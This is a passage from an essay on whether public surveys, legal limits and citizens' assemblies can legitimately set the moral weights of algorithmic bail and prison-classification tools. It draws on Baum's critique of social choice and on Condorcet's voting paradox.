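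Baum uses the term *social choice* for methods that derive a group's decision from its members' views. His examples of standing, meaning whose views count, include children, people with violent or cruel values, animals and future generations. A quarter of the world's population was under 15 when he wrote, and leaving them out would shift the results on issues where the young and old disagree. For bail, designers would have to decide whether to include prisoners, immigrants who cannot vote and teenagers whom the courts may soon judge as adults.

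A public vote cannot settle whether survey answers should decide a moral question, because someone has to decide who can vote. In the United States, for instance, women gained the right to vote through elections in which most eligible voters were men.

How a survey measures people's values matters because people do not have one consistent set of them. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount the future, with estimates ranging from −6% a year to infinity. At −6%, a benefit of $100 next year is worth about $106 today, and at an infinite rate it is worth nothing. Some of this variation came from what the studies asked about, but much of it seems to have come from how they asked. Baum also describes an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learned from her driving would speed, but if it asked her how people should drive, it would save fuel.

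In the 2016 survey on process fairness, most people accepted the use of a defendant's age if it made the predictions more accurate, but most rejected it if it increased racial disparity. In some tools, using age does both, so the designers of a bail survey could also report a majority for or against it by choosing which question to ask.

To show the difficulty with aggregation, Baum uses a paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Suppose that three people rank three bail tools:

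| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | Tool A | Tool B | Tool C |
| Person 2 | Tool B | Tool C | Tool A |
| Person 3 | Tool C | Tool A | Tool B |

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever tool the court picks, a majority would prefer another. If the court holds two votes in sequence, whoever sets the order decides the result.

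Measuring how strongly people feel may break the tie, but some people hold *protected values*, which they refuse to trade against anything. If one respondent thinks it is always wrong to judge a person by his friends, and another thinks it is always wrong to ignore information that could prevent a murder, a rule with finite weights has to misrepresent at least one of their views.

A weight estimated from a survey also combines two kinds of compromise. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, distinguish *moral aggregation*, which combines different values, from *social aggregation*, which combines different people's views. A low public weight on privacy could mean that everyone cares about it a little or that a few people care about it a great deal. A court might want to treat those situations differently, but it could not tell them apart from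 the weight alone.

Baum thinks these problems weaken the usual arguments for social choice to different degrees. The first argument is that crowds are wise, so their combined view will be better than one designer's. But judging which view is better requires a standard other than the crowd's own opinion, and someone has to choose it. The second is that designers can use the public's views to avoid making moral choices themselves. Baum thinks this argument fails. The third is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, which he finds admirable but of limited use in guiding designers.

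The best reply is that every alternative raises similar questions, as Baum says. An expert panel also needs someone to choose its members and a rule for resolving disagreements. A developer who decides alone gives standing only to himself. Baum grants that social choice can reduce how far designers impose their own views. That reduction could be large for a bail tool, because designers would make only a limited number of choices about the survey. They could publish those choices for others to check.

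This works only if the designers are honest. In a follow-up paper, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum considers people who deliberately exploit these choices. He suggests using ethics to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable and governance to prevent the others, but also considers giving up on social choice altogether. For bail, one precaution is to keep the company that sells a risk tool from commissioning the survey about it. The survey's designers could also publish the sample, questions and method of combination before collecting answers.

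### Who answers for the decision

Surveys could also make it easier for officials to avoid blame. Suppose Michigan had surveyed its residents and used their moral weights in its new system for assigning prisoners to security levels. A prisoner sent to a harsher unit because of his age might ask who had decided this was fair. He would have nobody to argue with, because the officials could point to the survey, the researchers could say they had only reported the answers, and the respondents would be anonymous.

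Many developers may welcome this arrangement. Baum suggests that some people favour social choice because they would rather not deal with ethics themselves, which he considers the weakest reason for favouring it.

The risk depends on how officials use the survey. If they treat it as evidence, the judgment remains theirs, just as a doctor who relies on a medical study is still responsible for the treatment. If they use it to predict public reaction, they still need a separate reason to think the decision is right. Officials can say that someone else decided only if they claim democratic legitimacy, and an opinion survey provides the weakest support for that claim.

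A survey can make officials more accountable if they have to respond to it in public. The lung committee gave reasons for departing from its survey, and critics could dispute them. A state could require a named official to approve each feature and to explain any decision that went against the survey. The official should also have to explain decisions that followed it, because majority agreement does not show why the rule is fair to a prisoner.

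### Law as a limit on the weights

A legislature can rule out some features or uses of a tool regardless of what a survey finds. Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on verifiable facts linked to the crime. A program that rated people's risk of committing a crime only by their personality and friends would probably be illegal in the EU, even if 90% of Europeans approved of it.

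Because of the word "solely", the ban does not cover many tools. A developer might avoid it by adding criminal records to the same questions about friends and personality. Laws like this can exclude the worst cases, but they cannot settle how much each property should count in the rest.

Legislators could also set a minimum weight. In the invented rule from earlier, friends' arrests passed with 5 for relevance minus 4 for the vicious cycle. Suppose the feature also scores 5 for disparity in outcomes, but the survey gives disparity a weight of zero, so the total is still +1. If the law required disparity to count at least a quarter as much as relevance, the total would be 5 − 4 − 1.25 = −0.25, and the court could not use the feature. The public's weights would still decide every case that the minimum did not affect.

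Legal limits deal with prejudice better than a survey can, and they make clear who is responsible, since voters can remove legislators. But majorities also elect legislators, and legal protections can weaken. In April 2025 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, the doctrine behind one of the eight properties in the bail survey. A state that had relied on federal enforcement to keep harmful features out of its risk tools would then have needed its own rules.

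### Citizens' assemblies and deliberation before voting

A *citizens' assembly* is a group of people, usually chosen by lottery to resemble the population. They hear from experts, question them, discuss the issue and make recommendations. This directly addresses the complaint that people answer surveys too quickly.

Van der Veer and colleagues (2021) describe two citizens' juries held in England in 2019. Each had 18 members, who spent five days considering whether an AI system's accuracy mattered more than its ability to explain its decisions. They generally preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but valued explanations at least as highly for hiring and criminal justice. Jurors had to trade one benefit for another, as respondents do in a conjoint survey, but they also had time to question the facts and explain their choices.

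In 2025 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab announced a forum using this method with several technology companies, including Meta, in which members of the public would discuss how AI agents should behave. Such a forum can give companies better-informed opinions than an ordinary survey. But it leaves Baum's questions open, because someone still has to choose the participants, write the background material and decide what the companies must do with the results.

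Discussion also has risks. Baum points out that groups can suffer from groupthink and favour their own members, and that individuals working mostly alone produced much of the best moral philosophy. In an assembly on bail, a confident former prosecutor might persuade people who know less about the courts, even if her argument is weak. Asking members for their private answers before and after the discussion would show how far she had moved them.

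Grgić-Hlača and colleagues note that companies and governments have set up boards to oversee algorithms, and that the choice of members has caused controversy. Answers in their survey varied with political views and experience of bail hearings, so they conclude that a board should be diverse in these respects as well as demographically. An assembly that matched the population by race and gender could still give unrepresentative answers if it consisted mostly of liberals with no experience of the courts.

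Assemblies are too small to estimate moral weights precisely. With 100 members, the margin of error for a single percentage is about 10 points. Assemblies are also too slow to consider every item in the COMPAS questionnaire. A state could therefore run the survey first and give the assembly only the difficult features, such as those that pass or fail depending on how researchers define a vicious cycle.

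The assembly might then reject a feature that the survey had approved. If the state wants evidence of what is right, it should usually give more weight to the assembly, provided its members' reasons are good. To predict how the public will react, it should rely on the survey, because most people will not have heard what the assembly heard. Neither group can bind a court unless a legislature has authorized it to, so elected representatives should make the final decision and explain it.
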